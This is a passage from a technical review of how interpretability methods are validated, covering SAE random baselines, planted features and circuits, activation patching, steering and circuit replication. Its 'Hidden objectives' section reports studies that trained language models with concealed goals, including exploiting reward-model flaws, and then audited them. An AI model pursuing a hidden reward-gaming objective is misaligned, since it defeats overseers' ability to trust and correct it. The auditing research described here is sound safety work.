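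The researchers used four measures. Explained variance shows how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. The interpretability measure tests whether a language model can use a feature's description to tell 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 that don't. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best tracks a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that feature predicts it. For causal editing, the researchers transfer some of the feature values for "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then answer that Paris is in Japan but that its inhabitants still speak French, and the score is the average of its success at changing the country and at keeping the language.

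On each measure, the best restricted version came close to the fully trained SAE, though the same version wasn't best on every measure. Explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85, interpretability 0.87 against 0.90, sparse probing 0.69 against 0.72, and causal editing 0.73 against 0.72. The scores are for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs.

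| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the soft-frozen version comes near the trained SAE on both reconstruction and editing, and it is less random than its name suggests. This layer has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This partial match is available to every feature in the dictionary and may account for much of the score, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance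 of lining up exactly with a given feature. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a match of at most 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69. Sparse probing fell only to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68, so those two measures seem rather insensitive to the exact directions.

The frozen-decoder version has a similar weakness as a control for sparse probing and interpretability. Both measures depend only on when a feature is active, which this version's encoder can still learn. The frozen-encoder version is the stricter test for both. It scored 0.64 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5, and about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7. With tens of thousands of random features to choose from, some will track sentiment reasonably well by luck.

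In the causal editing test, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, and the restricted versions scored 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would always leave the language alone, as required, but never move Paris to Japan. The similar scores on those layers therefore mean that the trained SAEs barely worked, not that the random ones worked well.

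Training does make a difference overall. The researchers made 30 comparisons on each of three measures, using two types of SAE, three layers and three seeds. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of sparse probing and 20 of causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict against SAEs. They recommend reporting the gap between a new SAE and all three baselines on each measure. This seems the right way to use the baselines, because readers need to know that random reading directions get 0.64 on sparse probing to interpret an SAE's score of 0.72.

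### Planted features

Random baselines can show that a score is uninformative, but not how many real features an SAE has missed. To measure this, Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had planted. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each input by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. They counted a planted feature as recovered if a direction in the SAE's dictionary closely matched it.

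When all the features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet these three explained about 67% of the variance. With so many directions in only 100 dimensions, many different combinations of 20 directions add up to nearly the same vector, so an SAE can reconstruct the inputs fairly well from the wrong directions. The researchers think TopK's strict limit on each input allows fewer of these alternative combinations.

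In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. The features they missed were the rare ones. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity and the most common 43% for about 99%, so representing the rest barely improves an SAE's reconstruction. This makes SAEs less promising for finding rare but dangerous behaviour.

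The artificial features occurred independently, whereas real ones often occur together. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 20 active features per SAE, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. But this advantage may not carry over to real models, because on Gemma the restricted versions of every type, including TopK, came close to the fully trained ones.

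The results depend heavily on how difficult the planted problem is. In a toy test by Heap and colleagues, an ordinary SAE recovered the planted features almost perfectly, as long as the sparsity penalty was in the right range and the dictionary was large enough. According to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier tests typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, while theirs used 32 times as many. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to that of a real language model, so the 7–9% can't be used to estimate how much SAEs find in one.

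### Planted circuits

Researchers can also build a whole algorithm into a network. *Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled network marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. The compiler determines where each intermediate value is stored, so the researchers know where to find it.

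When the true circuit is known, researchers can grade a method that searches for circuits. Suppose the true circuit has 10 connections and the method returns 12, of which 8 are correct. The method has found 80% of the circuit, and a third of the connections it returned are wrong. Without a known circuit, researchers can measure only how well the 12 connections reproduce the network's behaviour.

But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that does well on them may fail elsewhere. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to narrow this gap in *InterpBench* (2024) by training transformers to contain a chosen circuit. They swapped activations between inputs during training, requiring swaps inside the circuit to change the output as the program prescribes and swaps outside it to leave the output unchanged.

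The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network. But if nothing outside the circuit may affect the output, the network can't have backups like the heads that stood in for the name movers in GPT-2 small. A good circuit-finding method must therefore succeed on these benchmarks, but success doesn't show that it can handle redundancy.

### Easy features and hard ones

Planted features also show that the parts of a representation with the most variance aren't always the most important. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute several independent properties of an input, some easy and others harder, such as whether exactly one of two conditions holds. The networks learned to compute both kinds, but the easy properties accounted for much more of the variance in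 the hidden activations.

A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a network stores an easy property as +3 or −3 and an unrelated hard one as +1 or −1, each in its own unit. The easy property accounts for 90% of the variance, even if the output depends equally on both, so a dictionary that missed the hard property completely would still explain 90%. Now suppose a second network stores the same easy property but a different hard one, at the same strengths. If all the properties are independent and balanced, the linear CKA between the networks is 81/82, or 0.99, although they share only one of their two properties.

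The networks in this study were trained on artificial tasks, and repeating the measurement on a language model would require a full list of the properties the model computes. Still, the result supports the earlier warnings about explained variance and similarity scores.

### Hidden objectives

The most realistic answers that researchers have planted in networks so far are goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers taught their model about supposed flaws in such reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have learned the general goal of getting high scores from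 the reward model.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data discovered the objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. This suggests that access beyond conversation helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the training data contained strong clues.

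*AuditBench* (2026) found clearer differences between the tools. It trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI agent different sets of tools for finding the behaviours. Tools that inspect a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's outputs. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results.

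These audits are closer to practical use than any test on artificial activations, but a planted goal may still be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Researchers plant the goal with relatively short, focused training, which may leave more concentrated traces than a goal that forms gradually. Auditors who know they are taking part in a test also have good reason to expect a hidden goal. Including some models with no planted goal would show how often auditors report one anyway.

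## Interventions: whether the network uses what was found

A layer can contain information that the rest of the network ignores, such as the sign of z in network A, one of the two networks that compute |z|. The layer's activations would look the same if a later layer did use the sign, so recording more of them can't show whether the network uses it. To find out, researchers have to change an activation and see whether the output changes.

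### Three ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention is ablation. Researchers run the network on a set of inputs, run it again with one component's activation fixed at some value, often zero, and measure how much worse the output gets. Setting the second hidden unit to zero, for example, spoils network A only for negative z, but turns network B into 2 relu(z) + 1, which is wrong for every z above −1. (At −1 the unit is already at zero.)

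Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Over the inputs −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the second unit averages 0.3 in A and 1 in B. If we replace the unit with its average in each network, A outputs relu(z) + 0.3, which is wrong for positive inputs too. B outputs 2 relu(z), which is right at z = 0, where the zero replacement gave 1. The finding that A's second unit matters only for negative inputs therefore depends on replacing the unit with zero. Some researchers instead use activations from other inputs, or search for the value that does the least damage.

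Activation patching takes the replacement from a particular second input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give this example:

1. Run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but with the stored activation in place of the component's own.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". If it does, the component probably helps to recall where a landmark is.

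The component takes the patched value on some input, but the combination with the other activations may be new. If researchers patch B's second unit from z = 0.6 into a run on z = −0.6, the hidden activations become 0 and 1.6, and B outputs −0.6. No input in the range produces that pair, so the negative output is weak evidence about how B normally computes the absolute value.

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis by checking whether it correctly predicts the result of a patch. Suppose that in A, unit 1 holds the positive part of z, unit 2 holds the size of the negative part, and the output adds them. If researchers run A on 0.6 but take unit 2's value from a run on −0.8, the output should be 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and it is. The same test on B gives 2, so the hypothesis fails there. Researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange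 intervention accuracy.

The hypothesis holds for directions in B, though not for its individual units. In B, the first activation minus the second equals the size of the negative part minus 1. If researchers exchange that difference and hold the first activation fixed, the second activation becomes 0.8 and B also outputs 1.4. Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the search for such directions. It keeps the network's weights frozen and trains a change of coordinates until exchanges along the chosen coordinates give the predicted outputs (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*). By this test, A and B run the same algorithm, even though removing a unit affects them differently.

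### Erasing a concept and steering with it

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers can erase it. They take the concept's direction v, with length 1, and remove it from every activation vector h:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

They then check that a new probe no longer finds the concept, and measure how much worse the network performs.

The result depends on which direction researchers erase. B's second activation is z + 1, so a probe for z can read the direction (0, 1). Erasing that direction amounts to ablating the unit and spoils the output, which makes it look as if B needs z. But over the five inputs, B's activations rise with z along the direction (1, 2). After researchers erase this direction instead, the hidden activations are the same for z and −z, so no probe could recover the sign. B still outputs exactly |z|. Erasing the probe's direction spoiled the output because it also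 removed information about |z|.

A comparison task helps rule out such side effects. When Anthropic's researchers removed the strongest J-space directions, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero while scores on a knowledge test hardly changed, so the damage wasn't general.

In steering, the opposite of erasing, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations and check whether the concept appears in the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. Another language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

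The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
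| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose SAE features that detect better, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly. So a direction that separates texts well does not necessarily change the output. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection, so good detection may not require the network's activations.

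The low SAE score may be partly due to bad labels. The benchmark took its concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions, which the paper acknowledges often name single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore labelled SAE features for the larger Gemma model with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active throughout posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still did better than the features.

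That correction is fair but limited. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches per site, all for common tags, so their result shows that some SAE features steer well but doesn't establish that a typical one does. Their selection also included a filter for features with a strong effect on the output, but dropping it made only a modest difference. Features chosen just for when they are active mostly had the expected effect, which bears directly on whether networks use what researchers find in them.

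Successful steering shows that a direction can produce a concept in the output, but not that the model normally produces the concept that way. The steering strength can also be far above the direction's usual strength in the model. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

### When other components take over

Ablation can also miss components that matter. Suppose two units both have activation 1, and a later step outputs their sum, capped at 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1, so ablating them one at a time would make both seem useless, even though removing both reduces the output to 0.

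When part of a language model is ablated, other parts can change their behavior to compensate, as did the heads that took over from the name movers in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated, and that late feed-forward blocks normally lower the score of the most likely token. The compensation occurred even though the models were trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would have encouraged backups to develop.

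Researchers can measure self-repair because a head's direct contribution to a token's score is a known term in a sum. If a head adds 2 to the correct token's score, but replacing the head's output lowers the score by only 0.5, later layers have made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this in the attention heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text. Many heads in later layers had some but not all of their effect restored, which left a small but noticeable drop in score. A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head does little.

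Removing several components together would catch such backups, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs to test, not counting larger groups. Patching has a related problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a finding that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

### The dispute over patched directions

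Patching a whole component is fairly blunt, so researchers often patch a single direction v. They replace only the amount of v in the activation vector h:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

Makelov and colleagues argue that this kind of intervention can create a mechanism instead of finding one. Their example is a network that copies its input x using three hidden units, with activations (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second activation plus the third. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect it but is always 0, so only unit 3 carries the signal to the output.

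Patching the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, (0.71, 0.71, 0), from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly because it spreads the difference between the two inputs from unit 1 onto unit 2, which then changes the output for the first time. The result only makes it look as if this direction stored x.

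They report the same effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. DAS found a direction in a feed-forward block that seemed to record which name came first, although earlier work had found no significant role for the block. The block has 3,072 units but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Without the part that the output weights ignore, the reduction was 13.5%. Patching the whole block slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

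Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, include several of the researchers who developed DAS. They make three main objections:

- **The test rejects good explanations.** Both sides accept that unit 3 carries the signal in the copying network. But if researchers remove the part of its direction that the output ignores, the patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.
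- **The effect in GPT-2 is too small.** The 46.7% patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. A fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also count as a reduction of about 50%.
- **The second experiment was badly designed.** To change a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction will probably fail on any other pair.

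The first objection depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining direction shorter than 1. If researchers rescale it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, unit 3 keeps its whole effect. But so does the supposedly illusory direction, because only one direction in this network reaches the output. The copying network therefore doesn't support the test, which can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one here. GPT-2's feed-forward block is a better place to use the test because many directions there reach the output.

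On the second point, Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components usually contribute to one signal, so half of the preference is a large share for one component. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the block had learned to store the name's position.

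The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Wu and colleagues regard the effect as a fact about the geometry of the activations rather than an illusion, and the other side concedes that the "illusory" direction looks like the real one after a rotation of the copying network's hidden layer. Both groups found the name's position in the residual stream and almost no usable trace of it in the feed-forward block. In practice, a successful patch on a direction inside a feed-forward block needs further evidence, such as the result of patching the whole block.

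### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it. The success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing, a variant of activation patching, located the fact. The result held for other localisation methods, editing methods, models and datasets.

One of the editing methods, ROME, changes the output matrix W of a single feed-forward block:

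W′ = W + abᵀ

The block then adds a multiple of the vector a to the stream whenever its activations point along b, and ROME sets b to match the subject of the fact. ROME and a related method work well in early to middle layers, even for facts that causal tracing locates in other layers.

Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit can work by creating a new pathway through a layer that never stored the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the part of this direction that the output weights ignore, the edits failed almost completely. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the answer, but it means that a successful edit isn't evidence that the fact was stored in that layer. Nor is causal tracing a reliable guide to where an edit will work.

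### Activations that no input produces

Many interventions put a network into states it never reaches on its own. Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, a patch that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They also measured such departures in real models for three common methods: patching average differences, SAE reconstructions and DAS.

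An intervention's departure from natural activations is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. It is a problem if it triggers computation that natural inputs don't, although how much this matters depends on the claim being made. Grant and colleagues reduced these departures in a 7-billion-parameter model, without losing accuracy, by adding a penalty for them to DAS training, but the penalty doesn't specifically target the harmful ones.

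Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models to see how often interventions succeed for the wrong reason. A typical planted unit computes relu(u · x − b), where x is the input to a feed-forward block, u is a chosen direction, and b lies just above the largest value of u · x on any test prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on every test prompt unless an intervention pushes u · x above b. They could repeat each intervention with the pathways switched off and see whether the result changed.

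In one task, models chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When DAS was trained on models with ordinary planted pathways, those pathways supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of its successes. The obvious check, measuring the distance from an altered activation to the nearest natural one, identified these wrong-mechanism successes worse than guessing on this task, because they tended to lie closer to natural activations.

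Liu and Chen propose limiting each unit further along the network to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the intervention's effect disappears. This worked well when planted pathways pushed single units out of range, with detection scores of 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. First projecting the activations onto natural ones helped in only some models.

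The 81–100% figure is not an estimate for ordinary models, because the planted pathways were strong and DAS training rewards anything that changes the answer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of DAS's successes at matching verbs to subjects depended on such units when the researchers barred it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The check could miss unnatural combinations in all of these models.

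### Stitching two networks together

Similarity scores compare activations but don't measure whether a network can use them. Stitching tests this directly. Researchers take the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, freeze both, and train a simple map between them. If the combined network does the task about as well as the originals, the second network can use what the first represents.

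Networks A and B pass this test. If a₁ and a₂ are A's hidden activations, the map

b₁ = a₁, b₂ = a₁ − a₂ + 1

turns them into B's, and the rest of B then outputs |z|. Stitching can also succeed where CKA is low. The copy of A with an irrelevant third unit had a CKA of only 0.09 with A, but a map that drops the unit connects them perfectly. The reverse is less likely, because according to *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), a kernel measure of similarity related to CKA can be used to put an upper limit on the error after stitching.

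However, the map trains on the task, so it can do some of the work itself. For A and B, a different map also gives a perfect result:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/2, b₂ = 1

This map computes |z|/2 and passes it to B, which only has to double it. At z = −0.6, B receives the activations 0.3 and 1, a pair B never produces. The accuracy is the same as with the honest map. Researchers can estimate how much the map contributes by stitching from a network with random weights, whose early layers have learned nothing.

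In 2025, Smith, Mannering and Marcu pointed out a more serious failure, which *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) recounts. A stitched network can solve the task with cues that neither original network saw in training, so its success doesn't show that the two networks work alike. *Grounding Functional Similarity* proposes a stricter test that also considers which differences between inputs each network ignores. The test checks compatibility in both directions, and it revealed mismatches between robust and non-robust models that ordinary stitching had missed.

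## Repeating the analysis on other prompts, seeds and sizes

Interventions can show that a network uses a structure, but only in that network and on the prompts the researchers tried. To find out how widely the result holds, they have to repeat the analysis on other prompts, seeds and model sizes. They also have to decide what counts as finding the same structure again. Trott gives five criteria for matching components: function, position, timing in training, connections to other components and region of weight space. He treats function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, while the other four can strengthen the case.

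### When and where a simple head appears

To test timing and position, Trott chose a very simple kind of head, one that attends to the previous token. He studied 36 networks from the Pythia family, nine seeds in each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The developers of Pythia saved copies of each network during training. Trott ran 16 of these copies per network on ten English stories and scored every head on each sentence:

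R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of head h's attention at token i that goes to the previous token, and n is the number of tokens. If these shares are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 in a four-token sentence, the head's score is 0.8.

In networks of all four sizes, heads with high scores appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the best head in each of the 36 networks explained 95% of the variation. Larger networks developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores.

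The heads' positions were much less regular. In the smallest size, the strongest head was usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, the scores showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers. Someone who studied one seed could therefore expect another seed to develop such a head at about the same time, but not necessarily in the same layer.

Trott also correlated the training curves of pairs of networks. The average correlation was 0.99 for networks of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. The shared starting time is better evidence of similarity than these correlations, because any two curves that start low and rise to a plateau will correlate strongly. But all 36 networks learned from the same data, so networks trained on other text may develop these heads at a different time. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the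 networks use them to make predictions.

### The same task with different prompts

A circuit can fail to carry over to other prompts even within one network. Most methods for finding circuits estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, average these estimates over the prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Averaging assumes that the network handles every prompt in the same way.

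To see what happens when that assumption is false, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks. They measured how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour with the score

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

where m is the gap between the scores of the right and a wrong answer, and the empty circuit has all of its connections replaced with activations from another prompt. If the gap is 4 for the whole network, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit under test, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

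The two tasks were addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to complete a sentence about the contents of one box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. It combined the other two circuits, with 15% of its connections coming only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

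Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of people or the kind of names, but not what the task required. They found a separate circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit performed worse than the test variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

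| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object ("Mary and John") | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%) transferred in both directions. If each direction counts separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded (63%). Entity binding supplied 101 of the pairs, so the total depends heavily on it. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

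When a pair transfers in only one direction, one circuit may contain the other, or the two mechanisms may be different but share some parts. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a network uses different mechanisms for what people consider one task. They came from entity binding and from the indirect-object task, the source of one of the field's best-known circuits. A claim based on sentences about Mary and John in one word order may therefore fail even in the same network when the word order changes.

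### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can also look different when they perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. They varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control group. They repeated the extraction three times for each model and word group, which produced 75 circuits.

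Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. Other results suggest that these differences do not reflect a special mechanism for rare words. The connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also exchanged activations between prompts from different bands, and the models could use them interchangeably.

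Repeating the search within one band, with newly drawn words, also gave different circuits that did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When a network has several routes to an answer, the search can delete one and keep another, and small changes in the prompts affect which one it keeps. They call the resulting appearance of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization".

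The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In the six models where they had confirmed that the rules used different components, both the circuits and their computations differed. The test on Pythia could still have missed very small effects, or specialisation at particular word positions.

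The two studies are compatible because Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the prompts, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words. On sequence completion, the task closest to copying, all nine of Rai and colleagues' circuit pairs transferred in both directions. Their measurements also confirm that shared connections are a poor guide to shared function. The median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. Pairs that failed both ways had a lower overlap, 0.45, but still shared many connections.

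A researcher who finds two different circuits should therefore run each one on the other's prompts before claiming two mechanisms. The results also depend on which connections are kept during the test. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. If a head has 50 outgoing connections and the circuit includes two of them, the circuit is tested with 48 extra connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

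### Keeping the components that survive resampling

Changing the set of examples can be a way to improve a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, cite earlier work in which the circuits for one behaviour changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Their remedy is to repeat the search on many random parts of the example set:

1. Delete each example with probability p, and search for a circuit using the rest.
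2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
3. Keep the components that appear more than a fraction τ of the time, with a margin for sampling error. Reject those that are absent just as consistently, and leave out the undecided ones too.

They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the decision to keep or reject a component would stay the same after up to r changes to the example set, where

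r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Each change adds, removes or replaces one example. The image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives a limit of 1.17 changes, so the guarantee covers one change. Raising p to 0.9 would extend it to five changes, but each search would then use only about a tenth of the examples.

The certified circuits were smaller than the ordinary ones. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, both circuits had perfect accuracy, but the certified one used 13% of the model's connections and the ordinary one used 30%. In an image classifier, the components the method kept for "digital watch" responded to watch faces, while those it left out often responded to hands and wrists.

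The gains in accuracy on images are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a damaged network that answered "crocodile" to every picture would get a perfect score for crocodiles. Also, a circuit that is right where the full network is nearly always wrong isn't reproducing what the network does, so it isn't faithful in the usual sense.

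Certification shows that a circuit doesn't depend on one or two unusual examples. It is reasonable to require this before looking for the same circuit in other networks, but certification provides no evidence about those networks.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the size of the circuits in separately trained networks in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They first trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry their hidden activations forward. Each network had six hidden units and learned to classify the number of ones so far as odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate.

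To find the units that store this information, He and colleagues used interchange interventions. Suppose a network reads 110 and then 010. The sequence has three ones, so the answer is "odd". The researchers then run the network on 100 and copy the activations of some of its units into the first run after the third digit. If those units store whether the count is odd, the network should answer "even", as if it had read 100 and then 010. They tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of three-digit strings and defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units they had to copy to get the expected answer more than 90% of the time.

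Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. A researcher who studied only one of the two-unit networks would have found a number that was wrong for two-thirds of the group.

The circuit sizes don't show that the 30 networks use different algorithms. The method exchanges whole units, so it finds a larger circuit in a network that spreads the same information over more units. Networks A and B, the two that compute |z|, differ when researchers exchange single units, but exchanging the right directions shows that they follow the same algorithm.

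He and colleagues ran a similar test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture from Stanford's Mistral project. They exchanged the outputs of attention heads at the last word and checked whether the model switched to the other name. The switch took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. This is far fewer than the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, because the test identifies only heads that carry the answer at the last position, not those that help work it out earlier.

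The difference between three heads and two isn't due to the seed alone. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on different data and with a different procedure from the five Mistral models, which differ from each other only in their seeds. The five Mistral models had circuits of the same size at the 90% threshold, but at 95% some needed two heads and others three.

Circuit size also depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold. If the best pair of heads succeeds 91% of the time in one network and 89% in another, a 90% threshold gives a circuit size of two for the first and at least three for the second, even though the networks are almost the same. In one of the Mistral models, the circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task hardly changed. The success rates of the best single head, pair and trio are therefore more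 informative than the circuit size alone.

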